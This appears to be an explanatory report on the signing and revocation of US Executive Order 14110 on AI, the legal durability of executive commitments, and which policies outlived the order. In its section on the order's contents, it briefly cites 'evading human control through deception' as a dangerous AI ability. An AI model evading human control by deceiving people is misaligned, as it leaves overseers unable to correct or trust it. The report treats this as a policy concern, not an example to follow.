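# The Revocation of Executive Order 14110 and How Far Executive Commitments on AI Can Be Relied On

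## How a president commits the US government, and how a successor can undo it

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. When signed, it was the broadest action on AI safety the US government had taken. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch, meaning the departments, agencies and officials who carry out federal law. The US government has made many of its promises about AI in executive orders or similar forms. How far anyone can rely on these promises depends partly on what the law requires of a later president who wants to drop them.

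Some terms from AI policy recur in these promises. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so the models covered by the term keep changing. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the number of FLOPs used to train a model is a rough measure of its scale. Regulators like to use this number as a threshold because developers can estimate it before training starts, though it measures the amount of computation rather than the model's ability. Pre-deployment testing here means testing by a government body before a model's public release, often for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

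### Where an executive order gets its force

The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them. In *Executive Orders*, a legal primer for the Congressional Research Service (the research staff of Congress), Richards (2021) traced an order's legal force to either the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution, such as command of the armed forces, or a power that Congress has delegated by statute. Orders on domestic matters usually need a statute. The Defense Production Act of 1950 matters for AI because it lets the president require companies to report on the defence industrial base. In April 2020, President Trump used the act's power over the allocation of scarce materials to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic.

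Courts judge a disputed order by a framework that Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952, when the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. A president's authority is strongest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when the action goes against the will of Congress. Where Congress has been silent, the outcome is hard to predict. The limit on spending is firmer, because a president cannot use an order to spend money that Congress has not appropriated.

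An executive order binds government officials and usually affects private people and companies only indirectly. An AI developer has to comply only if a statute lets the president or an agency impose a duty on it, or if it wants a federal contract and has to accept the terms.

An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, but a successor can normally revoke it with a new order, without asking Congress or the courts. President Kennedy set up a review procedure for orders in 1962, with steps at the budget office and the Justice Department, but presidents have skipped it without legal consequence. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules, does not treat the president as an agency, so a president can revoke an order without publishing a draft, taking public comments or giving reasons. An order can also take effect before it appears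 in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024). Transition teams can therefore have revocations drafted and ready for inauguration day.

Presidents can easily reverse each other's orders. In April 1992, for example, President George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, George W. Bush reinstated the requirement in February 2001, and Obama revoked it again in January 2009.

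Congress can stop the cycle by codifying an order, which means putting its terms into a statute. It did so with a series of orders imposing sanctions on Russia, and a president who wants to lift those sanctions must now follow the statute's procedure. Congress seldom undoes an order, because a president who wants to keep it can veto the bill. Richards cites a study which found that Congress had modified fewer than 4% of executive orders.

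### The other forms a commitment can take

A presidential memorandum differs from an executive order mostly in name. There are more than twenty types of presidential directive, according to Good Authority's *Good to know executive orders and their cousins*, and the Justice Department's lawyers concluded in 2000 that a directive's legal effect depends on its substance, not its title. A president can issue a memorandum alone, and a successor can end it the same day. The public may notice a memorandum less, because it goes into the Federal Register only if the president decides it has general legal effect.

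Agency guidance is advice or instruction that a department, or the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in the White House, issues without formal rulemaking. It can shape what agencies buy and how they use AI. The issuing body can usually withdraw it within days or weeks by issuing another document, though a court may ask for reasons if people depend on the guidance.

A proposed rule is a draft regulation that an agency has published for public comment. It is not binding. The agency can withdraw it by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, or leave it unfinished for years without announcing anything.

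A final rule is a regulation that an agency has completed and published under a power Congress gave it. The agency normally makes one through notice and comment, in which it publishes a draft, takes public comments, answers the significant ones and explains its decision. To repeal the rule, the agency must go through the same steps, which commonly takes many months and may be followed by years in court.

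Passing or repealing a statute requires the approval of both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. A Senate minority can usually block either one by filibustering (refusing to end debate), because ending debate requires the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. Courts can strike a statute down, and Congress can refuse to fund it without changing its text.

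The president negotiates a treaty and can ratify it only if two-thirds of the senators present consent. Most treaties let a party withdraw after a notice period, often six months or a year, and presidents have done so without a new Senate vote. An executive agreement is an international agreement that the president makes without the Senate's two-thirds vote. If it rests only on the president's own authority, a successor can end it without congressional approval, after giving any notice the agreement requires.

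Voluntary agreements with companies are the least binding form of commitment. A company promises the White House or an agency that it will, for example, submit its models for testing, and usually no court can enforce the promise. Either side can withdraw immediately, and the government can also let the agreement lapse by no longer asking the company to do what it promised.

| Form | Who makes it | Who can end it, and how | Usual speed |
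|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | President | Any later president, by a new order | Same day |
| Presidential memorandum | President | Any later president, by a new directive | Same day |
| Agency guidance | Department or OMB | The issuing body, by a new document | Days to weeks |
| Proposed rule | Agency | The agency, by notice or by inaction | Days, or no date at all |
| Final rule | Agency, under a statute | The agency, by notice and comment; Congress, by resolution; a court | Months to years |
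| Statute | Congress and president | Congress and president; a court | Often years |
| Treaty | President, with two-thirds of the Senate | President in practice, under the treaty's terms | Often 6 to 12 months |
| Executive agreement | President | President, under the agreement's terms | At once, or after notice |
| Voluntary agreement | Companies and government | Either side, by stopping | At once |

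### Why a finished rule is harder to drop

The leading case concerns car safety. In 1977 the Transportation Department required new cars to have "passive restraints", meaning airbags or automatic seatbelts, phased in from the 1982 model year. Its road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981. His transportation secretary reopened the rule in February, the agency delayed it by a year in April, and by the autumn it had taken comments, held hearings and rescinded the rule.

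The agency argued that it no longer expected much benefit from the rule, which would cost around $1 billion, because manufacturers planned to comply in about 99% of cars by installing automatic belts, most of which an owner could detach and leave detached. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, Justice White (1983) rejected this argument for the Supreme Court. If detachable belts would not work, the obvious response was to require airbags, but the agency's explanation of the repeal never discussed that option. All nine justices agreed on this point. The Court held that an agency rescinding a rule must give a "reasoned analysis" for the change, and that judges will consider only the reasons the agency gave at the time, not those its lawyers think of later.

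The ruling sent the matter back to the agency, which could have rescinded the rule again with better reasons. The insurers who had sued did not get airbags promptly either. The agency had earlier delayed the rule's deadline to September 1982, which had already passed by the time of the ruling, and it had told the lower court that manufacturers could not comply before September 1985.

In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same duty to a policy that was not a formal rule. Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) protected about 700,000 people from deportation and made them eligible for work permits. As Ballotpedia points out, the Department of Homeland Security had created the programme in 2012 by a memo that never went through rulemaking. The Trump administration tried to end it in September 2017, arguing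 that it was unlawful. The Court found the decision arbitrary by five votes to four, because the department had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the associated benefits, or weighed how far people had come to rely on the programme. Here too the government could try again, but the ruling came in June 2020, when most of the presidential term was over.

A finished rule therefore mainly delays reversal and leaves a record that the next administration has to address. Someone must also challenge the repeal in court and show that it injures them. Insurers, who pay for crashes, could do that for airbags, and the people DACA protected could do it for DACA. A good plaintiff is harder to think of for a rule that makes AI developers report to the government, because the companies most directly affected would often welcome its repeal. If the rule is new, or nobody has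 yet had to comply with it, the agency also has little reliance to weigh.

The duty to give reasons may also weaken. Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, writes in The Regulatory Review's *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026) that the Supreme Court reaffirmed the duty in 2024 and 2025. But he fears that justices who hold closely to the wording of statutes could cut it back, because the Administrative Procedure Act forbids "arbitrary and capricious" action without defining the phrase. Pierce would like courts to demand reasons from presidents too, though he concedes that no statute requires this.

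On 9 April 2025, President Trump directed agencies to prioritize repealing rules that are unlawful under ten recent Supreme Court decisions (law firm alert, *Trump Directs Agencies to Quickly Repeal Unlawful Regulations, Without Notice-and-Comment*, 2025). The White House memorandum, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, uses an exception that lets agencies skip notice and comment for "good cause". Courts have tended to read that exception narrowly, and repeals that rely on it can still be challenged in court.

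### How a rule can fail without an ordinary repeal

An agency can keep a rule without enforcing it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to bring an enforcement action. DACA fell outside that principle because the programme gave people benefits as well as protecting them from enforcement. A decision not to pursue companies that ignore a reporting rule looks much more like the one in *Chaney*. An agency can make that decision without notice or public reasons, and the next administration can reverse it the same way.

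Congress can overturn a new agency rule faster than ordinary legislation allows. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send each new rule to Congress, which for a limited period can overturn it by a joint resolution. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2021), thirty senators can force a resolution out of committee, opponents cannot filibuster it, and a simple majority in each house is enough if the president signs. The law then treats the rule as if it had never had effect, and the agency may not issue another in "substantially the same" form unless Congress passes a new law to allow it. This restricts later administrations that might want the rule back more than an ordinary repeal would.

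Presidents seldom sign the repeal of their own administration's rules, so the tool works best just after the White House has changed parties, against rules that the outgoing administration finished late in its term. By November 2021 Congress had overturned 20 rules in this way, all in Congresses that began as a new party took over the presidency: one in 2001–2002, sixteen in 2017–2018 and three in 2021–2022.

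### Text, activity and capacity

Revocation ends a legal text, but the activity the text ordered can continue, and so can the capacity that activity built up (trained staff, equipment, contacts with companies, and knowledge of how to do the work). The text, the activity and the capacity can each end while the others continue.

In his first week in office, President Obama signed an order as a step towards closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay, but the facility was still open in 2024. Congress can also block an activity without repealing the order behind it. Between 1997 and 2009, it passed successive spending laws that barred money for a legal office President Roosevelt had provided for by order in 1943. Revoking an order, in turn, does not automatically undo what agencies have done under it. When Obama revoked two of George W. Bush's orders on rulemaking in 2009, he also had to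 instruct agencies to rescind the rules, guidelines and policies they had adopted to carry out those orders.

Capacity is the slowest of the three to rebuild. The union notice could be repeatedly imposed and revoked over seventeen years with little disruption, since little more than a poster depended on it. Testing a frontier model before deployment requires specialists whom AI companies also want to hire, and access that the companies must agree to give. A president can restore the text of a revoked order in an afternoon, but specialists who left in the meantime may not come back. If they stay, an agency may be able to continue the work under its ordinary statutory powers and budget after the order is revoked.

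## What Executive Order 14110 required, and how it was revoked

Executive Order 14110 lasted 448 days. In it, Biden assigned tasks to more than 50 federal bodies, from writing test guidelines for AI models to easing visa rules for AI researchers, and most of the deadlines fell within a year. Within weeks of the signing, Trump was promising to cancel the order. He later revoked it in a list of 78 revocations.

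### Why Biden acted by order

Congress was debating AI in 2023, but no broad AI bill was close to passing. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was pressing for legislation. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who led the House's AI caucus, praised Biden's order and said Congress still had to pass a law.

The White House had already asked companies for voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Meta, pledged to have inside and outside experts test their models before release and to share information about risks with governments and with one another. They also promised to protect their unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Eight more companies signed in September. Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration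 Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

Biden could do somewhat more with an order, because it let him give agencies tasks and deadlines. He also used the Defense Production Act to turn part of the pledge to share safety information into a duty, requiring developers of the largest models to report their training plans and test results to the Commerce Department.

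### What the order contained

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) opens with eight principles, and later sections assign agencies work under each. The table pairs each area with an action agencies took in the first year, from a list the White House (2024) published on the order's anniversary.

| Area | Example from the first year |
|---|---|
| Safety and security | The Energy Department expanded its tools for testing whether models add to nuclear risks |
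| Innovation and competition | A pilot programme gave over 150 research teams access to computing power and other AI resources |
| Workers | The Labor Department published principles for employers that use AI |
| Equity and civil rights | The government issued guidance on AI in tenant screening and housing advertisements |
| Consumers, patients and students | The health department set up a programme to track harm from AI in health care |
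| Privacy | Two agencies started a research network on privacy-protecting technology |
| The government's own use of AI | Agencies hired over 250 AI specialists, and OMB issued a government-wide policy |
| Leadership abroad | The United States sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on AI, which passed unanimously |

The most important term in the order for AI safety was "dual-use foundation model". Biden defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many contexts, that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. His three examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.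 A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using the dangerous abilities.

Executive Order 14110 did not require a licence to develop an advanced model, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had supported licensing. It also did not ban any high-risk uses of AI or make companies disclose their training data.

### How much of the work agencies finished

*By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counted 150 separate requirements in the order, about two thirds of them in the sections on safety, innovation and the government's own use of AI. The most common subject was hiring, with 21 requirements meant to bring AI specialists into government, which had too few to do much of the work Biden was ordering. Safety standards and testing, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, and chemical, biological,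 radiological and nuclear risks together accounted for another 23.

Biden set fixed deadlines for 72% of the requirements in Executive Order 14110, and 94% of those deadlines fell within a year. Researchers suggested in November 2023 that the White House might be hurrying because a new president could revoke the order.

In January 2024 the White House (2024) announced that agencies had completed every task due within 90 days, and in October it claimed they had completed every task for the first year on schedule, more than one hundred in all. Using public evidence, Stanford HAI could confirm 11 of the 21 requirements that the White House called complete at 90 days and 49 of the 69 it called complete at 180 days (*Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*).

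A task that Stanford HAI's tracker left unconfirmed may still have been finished, because the researchers required public evidence other than the White House's own fact sheets. In January 2024, for example, the White House listed the reporting requirement for large models as done, but the tracker lists it as "in progress", partly because the Commerce Department had not said which companies had to report. The researchers last updated the tracker's findings in June 2024, so it can't be used to check the claim the White House made that October.

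The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, could see internal documents and interview officials. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that agencies had fully carried out all 13 of the requirements it examined, which were due by the end of March 2024. This is better evidence than a fact sheet, but GAO had selected only requirements on management and hiring with clear deliverables. Agencies met three of the 13 by setting up or convening a council or task force, and two required an agency only to "consider" something. The result therefore shows that agencies followed instructions promptly, but it is weak evidence about whether AI had become safer.

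### Praise, objections and an early poll

Democrats in Congress mostly welcomed the order. The American Civil Liberties Union liked the provisions on discrimination but was uneasy about those on policing and national security. Other civil rights advocates praised the order while asking Congress for stronger rules.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, said the order created "barriers to innovation disguised as safety measures". The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, NetChoice and the Software and Information Industry Association, made similar objections. Amazon and Meta belong to all three groups and had signed the voluntary pledges three months before the order. Large developers were evidently willing to make promises about safety while their trade associations opposed a government programme built on those promises.

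The public seemed more favourable. The AI Policy Institute's *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations* reports that 69% of 1,132 registered voters surveyed supported the order and 15% opposed it, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. Among Republicans, 64% supported it.

This result calls for caution because the AI Policy Institute is a think tank that campaigns for limits on AI development. It also dated the poll to the day Biden signed the order, so most respondents could have known little about the order beyond the pollster's description. However, a separate survey by Ipsos, a commercial pollster, is consistent with the result. More than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans supported developing standards to test that AI systems are safe, according to *There’s strong bipartisan support for Biden’s executive order on AI*.

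### From campaign promise to revocation

Agencies and companies had more than a year's warning of the revocation. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel the order "on Day One" and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech (The Washington Times, 2024). The Republican platform, released on 8 July 2024, repeated the pledge to cancel the order, calling it "dangerous" and accusing Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI development (Defense One, 2024). By December 2024 observers widely expected the repeal, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Should Keep His New AI and Crypto Czar, David Sacks, Accountable* (2024) noted.

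Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 by signing Executive Order 14148. That order, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), lists 67 executive orders and 11 presidential memoranda for revocation. The AI order is the 59th item, between one on vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening section, Trump justifies the whole list by criticising diversity programmes, open borders, and "climate extremism", which he says raised inflation. He does not mention AI there, so he gave no reason that applied to the AI order, and the law does not require one.

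In Order 14148, Trump also told the heads of two White House policy councils to review everything agencies had done under the 78 actions and to "rescind, replace, or amend" it as appropriate. Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI was not among the 78, but Trump gave his national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind.

Trump gave reasons specific to AI three days later, when he signed Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), called Biden's requirements "onerous and unnecessary government control" that would stifle private innovation and threaten American technological leadership. The fact sheet also mistakenly says that the new order revoked Biden's,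 which the text of Order 14179 describes as already revoked.

The second order mainly dealt with the actions agencies had already taken under Order 14110. In it, Trump made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025) and told three senior advisers to review all of these actions and identify any that conflicted with that policy. Agency heads had to suspend, revise or rescind the conflicting actions, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed. If a change would take time, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. OMB had 60 days to revise its two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and the advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

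Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for most of the order's reporting duties. He also wanted American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, and for that he used emergency powers, adding to a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in April 2015. The laws behind those powers require presidents to keep Congress informed. On 17 March 2025, eight weeks after revoking the order, Trump reported the revocation to the Speaker of the House in a three-sentence letter. Congress did not have to approve the revocation, and the 2015 emergency stayed in force.

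In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended more than 90 federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure such as data centres and power supply, and promote American leadership in diplomacy and security. Most of the plan was about removing obstacles to AI companies and exporting American technology, and it instructed officials to remove references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from the government's AI risk guidance. But it also recommended that the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks and fund research on understanding and controlling AI systems. Trump's advisers therefore kept some of the safety aims of the order he had revoked, but in a policy document, which any president can discard even more easily than an order.

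### Why finished work did not disappear with the order

Revoking the order ended Biden's instructions to his agencies, but it did not remove the specialists they had hired or withdraw the reports they had published. Agencies had also issued some documents under their own powers. For instance, the health department had completed a rule on the transparency of algorithms in certified health software, and it can repeal that rule only through rulemaking.

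Trump's lawyers evidently had this in mind when they drafted Order 14179. The order tells agencies to rescind earlier actions "consistent with applicable law" and lets them "propose" a rescission when they cannot act at once. The clause on exemptions may matter more in practice, because an agency that exempts the companies a rule covers can remove most of the rule's effect long before any repeal is final.

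Outside observers could not tell at first how much would survive the revocation. In January 2025 the Conference Board, a business research group, judged that agencies had already completed much of the work, and noted that Trump had left in place a separate Biden order on building data centres on federal land. In the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*, lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth wrote that it was unclear whether the revocation affected final rules based partly on the order. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation expected the US AI Safety Institute to continue for now, since the Commerce Department had created it under older powers.

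Unfinished work was more vulnerable. Fortune (2025) reported that Eric Gastfriend, the executive director of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said agencies had frozen work on Biden's AI policies before Trump signed the second order. This is one advocate's account, but it is plausible, because officials have little reason to continue a project they expect a new president to drop, and no court would make them.

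### The case for repeal

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argued that the White House should have worked with Congress first. He said in R Street's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order* that Biden "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed growing bipartisan momentum for legislation by asserting so much authority on his own. It is hard to know how much momentum there was, since no bill was near passage when Biden signed the order. But Thierer is right that acting alone was a weakness, because the opposing party had no part in the order and so no reason to defend it, and Trump could present its repeal as a return to normal.

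Trump also had democratic grounds for revoking the order. He told voters more than a year in advance that he would do it, his party put it in its platform, and he won the election. If Biden was entitled to set AI policy by executive order, so was his successor.

Nearly all of the order's 150 requirements fell on federal bodies, and the direct duties on companies were mostly reporting, so the claim that it heavily burdened companies is less convincing. Critics could reply that agencies might later have turned its guidelines and reports into binding rules. That fear was reasonable in 2023, but it concerned rules that did not yet exist.

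*White House Orders Muscular AI Policy*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, criticized the order for targeting hypothetical rather than actual risks and for using the amount of computation in training, a poor measure of danger. The second criticism has some force, but Biden's threshold applied only until the Commerce Department defined better technical conditions, which he had told it to do and to update regularly. The focus on hypothetical risks was a deliberate precaution, and whether it was wise depends on how quickly one expects dangerous abilities to arrive and how much a report costs a company.

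### Whether public support protects an order

A 2023 poll found that nearly two thirds of Republicans supported the order, which suggested that Trump risked losing some political support by revoking it.

By the summer of 2024 Republican opinion was less clear, but most Republicans still did not favour repeal. Robertson (2024), in *What voters want on AI from Trump*, reported an online poll of nearly 1,000 people in which 43% of Republicans favoured repealing the order, 20 points more than among Democrats. The two polls asked different questions, so comparing them cannot show whether Republican support for the order had fallen. In the later poll, 48% of Trump's voters thought he should put protecting Americans from AI ahead of beating China, the same share as among Biden's voters. Only 3% of Trump's voters wanted to remove all regulations on AI.

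Trump revoked the order anyway, and three factors help explain why he could. In July 2024, AI was not yet a top concern for American voters (Fortune, 2024), so few people were likely to change their vote over it. He revoked the order together with 77 other actions, many of them on subjects his supporters cared about far more. And the supporters who told a pollster they liked the order lost nothing personally when it was revoked, so unlike the people DACA protected, they had no grounds to sue.

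The repeal does not seem to have reflected a change in what voters wanted, either. In a poll dated two days after the revocation, the AI Policy Institute (2025) found that 64% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats sided with those arguing for cybersecurity requirements. In May 2026, POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) found that only 13% of Trump's 2024 voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, while about three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies. By then, fear of job losses had made AI a more pressing subject. Public opinion may influence what a president adopts next or help a bill through Congress, but it did not keep Order 14110 in force in January 2025.

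## Which parts of the order outlived it

Seventy-three days after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, his budget office reissued most of Biden's policy on the government's own use of AI, under a new number and with a different emphasis. A rewrite of the policy on screening synthetic DNA orders, which Biden had also promoted, stalled before it was finished. The parts that lasted best had other support, such as a statute, an earlier Trump order, or the new administration's own wish to use more AI.

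### The government's own use of AI

In March 2024, Shalanda Young, OMB's director under Biden, issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). It required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses. Agencies also had to apply minimum safeguards wherever AI could affect people's safety or rights. They had to stop using any system that did not meet the safeguards by 1 December 2024, unless it had an extension or a waiver.

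On 3 April 2025, OMB replaced that memorandum with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for agencies' slow adoption of AI. Yet Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) concluded that OMB had reinforced Biden's structure instead of dismantling it. This fits the main elements, but the details of M-25-21 give agencies more room.

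| Element | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | Required in every agency | Required in every agency |
| Inventory of AI uses | Yearly and public | Yearly and public |
| Risk categories | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" | "High-impact" |
| Exempting a use presumed to be risky | Chief AI officer decides after a documented risk assessment and reports to OMB within 30 days | Another official may decide, notifying the chief AI officer in writing; OMB can ask to see the decision |
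| Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, staff training | Required | Required |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable, for rights-impacting AI | Required when appropriate |
| Telling people that AI led to a decision against them | Required for rights-impacting AI | Dropped |
| Letting people choose a human instead | Required where practicable, for rights-impacting AI | Dropped, except in some pilots |
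| Checking for unequal performance across demographic groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | Dropped as a separate duty |
| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified |
| Deadline for safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

OMB also shortened the list of uses that agencies must presume to be risky. Brookings notes that the new list omits some uses in election infrastructure and the copying of a person's likeness without consent.

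The chief AI officers kept their posts, but their duties changed. The White House called them "change agents and AI advocates", according to Engadget's *White House wants federal agencies to maximize the use of 'American AI'*. Young had listed promoting equity among their duties, while M-25-21 puts promoting adoption first. The officers must still track high-impact uses and oversee compliance. At least 57 agencies had appointed one by July 2024, so most did not need to make a new appointment.

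The later deadline may have mattered more than any single deletion. Biden's deadline had passed seven weeks before the revocation, although agencies could ask OMB for up to a year longer. M-25-21 gave agencies another 365 days to document much the same work, during which they could keep running untested systems without missing a deadline.

Reporters then asked 28 agencies how they had met the new date. The results, in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, were mixed:

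- The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them, which exempted them from the requirements.
- NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.
- The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses.
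- The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, did not sort its uses by risk at all.

The safeguards still had some practical effect fifteen months after the revocation, since several agencies paused, withdrew or reclassified systems because of them. Readers cannot judge from the answers how good the tests were, because the agencies were reporting on themselves.

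The safeguards cover high-impact uses, which are a small part of the total. Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Government Executive (2026) reported that 445 uses were high-impact, 215 of them at Veterans Affairs. Some of the overall growth came from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, largely because it began listing research projects it had previously left out.

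Officials can also shrink the high-impact category without amending the memorandum. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Under M-25-21, AI used in hiring is presumed to be high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for the decision, so the advice is defensible. But it could remove the safeguards from a common and consequential use of AI.

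### How far two statutes explain the replacement

Congress had passed two laws on federal use of AI before Biden signed his order, and both appear in Title 40 of the U.S. Code. Under the AI in Government Act of 2020, OMB must issue a memorandum on how agencies acquire and use AI, then update it every two years for ten years. Each agency has 180 days to publish a plan for following each version. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires public inventories of AI uses for five years. It also requires OMB to develop a way to align AI contracts with its guidance.

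These laws are a good explanation of why OMB replaced M-24-10 instead of just withdrawing it, since withdrawal alone would have left Congress's instruction unfulfilled. The next update was not due until March 2026. OMB acted a year early because Trump had told it to in Order 14179, as Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025) points out.

OMB had also been slow to carry out the 2020 act before Biden's order. The act required the first memorandum by September 2021, but OMB issued it, as M-24-10, two and a half years late. Biden's order gave OMB 150 days to do the same job, and OMB issued the memorandum on the last day. A statute may keep a duty in force from one president to the next, but in this case officials acted on it only when a sitting president wanted the work done.

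Congress had also asked for fairly little, and a much weaker memorandum would probably have satisfied both laws. The 2020 act directs OMB to "recommend approaches" for removing barriers to AI and to "identify best practices" for preventing discrimination. Neither act requires agencies to appoint chief AI officers or to switch off systems that lack safeguards.

The statutes did constrain OMB where their terms were specific. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report collectively on twenty everyday uses, such as transcribing meetings or drafting documents. It explains that "statutory obligations" prevent agencies from omitting these uses entirely. M-25-21 likewise cites the 2020 act when it tells agencies to mitigate unlawful discrimination, though it drops most of Biden's specific duties on the subject.

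The chief AI officers and the safeguards more likely survived because the new administration found them useful. Trump wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly, which is easier when each agency has a senior official in charge of it. He had also called for trustworthy federal AI in a 2020 order, which OMB cites repeatedly in M-25-21. This kind of support can disappear more easily than a statute, but the statutory support is temporary too. The inventory requirement lapses around the end of 2027 unless Congress renews it. The 2020 act lasts into the 2030s, but it required a public draft only for the first memorandum, so OMB can rewrite the policy without taking comments.

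### Contracts and grants

At the same time, OMB replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum on buying AI, M-24-18, with M-25-22, which applies to solicitations issued after 1 October 2025. Brookings found most of the principles unchanged, including competition among suppliers and attention to risk. The new memorandum is firmer on some points. It bars suppliers from training commercial models on the government's non-public data without explicit consent, and it urges agencies to buy American AI. Neither memorandum binds suppliers directly, so the terms have to appear in contracts or procurement rules.

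The procurement advice in M-25-21 drops a recommendation about frontier models. In M-24-10, Young had encouraged agencies to write testing requirements into contracts for generative AI, particularly for dual-use foundation models. These could include the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave badly. Most of the surviving policy concerns uses such as benefit decisions, medical tools and policing, so it offers little protection against the most dangerous abilities of new models.

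Neither administration extended the safeguards to grants. Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, searched 40,514 federal funding notices published between 2009 and 2024 and found 407 that funded AI or encouraged its use. Only nine grant programmes set criteria or conditions specific to AI. Biden's biosecurity policy was an exception, because it did use research funding to control risk.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

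Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. Screening an order means checking whether the sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Biden included screening in Order 14110 because AI might help someone design a harmful sequence, though that person would still need to get it made.

The White House science office published a screening framework in April 2024. Researchers with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that followed it, which would give suppliers a commercial reason to screen. This requirement was due to start on 26 April 2025.

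On 5 May 2025 Trump signed Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, which gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order kept the framework's aim and called for screening that the government can verify, backed by penalties. The AI Action Plan, published that July, also recommended that federally funded institutions use only suppliers with strong screening, and that the government enforce this instead of relying on suppliers' own declarations.

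The 90-day deadline passed in early August 2025 without a replacement. Trump's May order had not withdrawn the 2024 framework, but funding agencies had little reason to start enforcing a text that officials were about to rewrite. The funding condition lost its force within days of its start date, although Trump had said he wanted a stricter one. No federal statute required suppliers to screen at the time, and those that chose not to faced no general federal penalty. That left the voluntary guidance the health department issued in October 2023 and the screening that many large suppliers already did by agreement among themselves.

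### NIST's guidance and the national security memorandum

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and houses CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models. NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, nine months before Order 14110, after Congress asked for one in a 2020 statute. Biden's order led NIST to add a companion document on generative AI, also voluntary, in July 2024.

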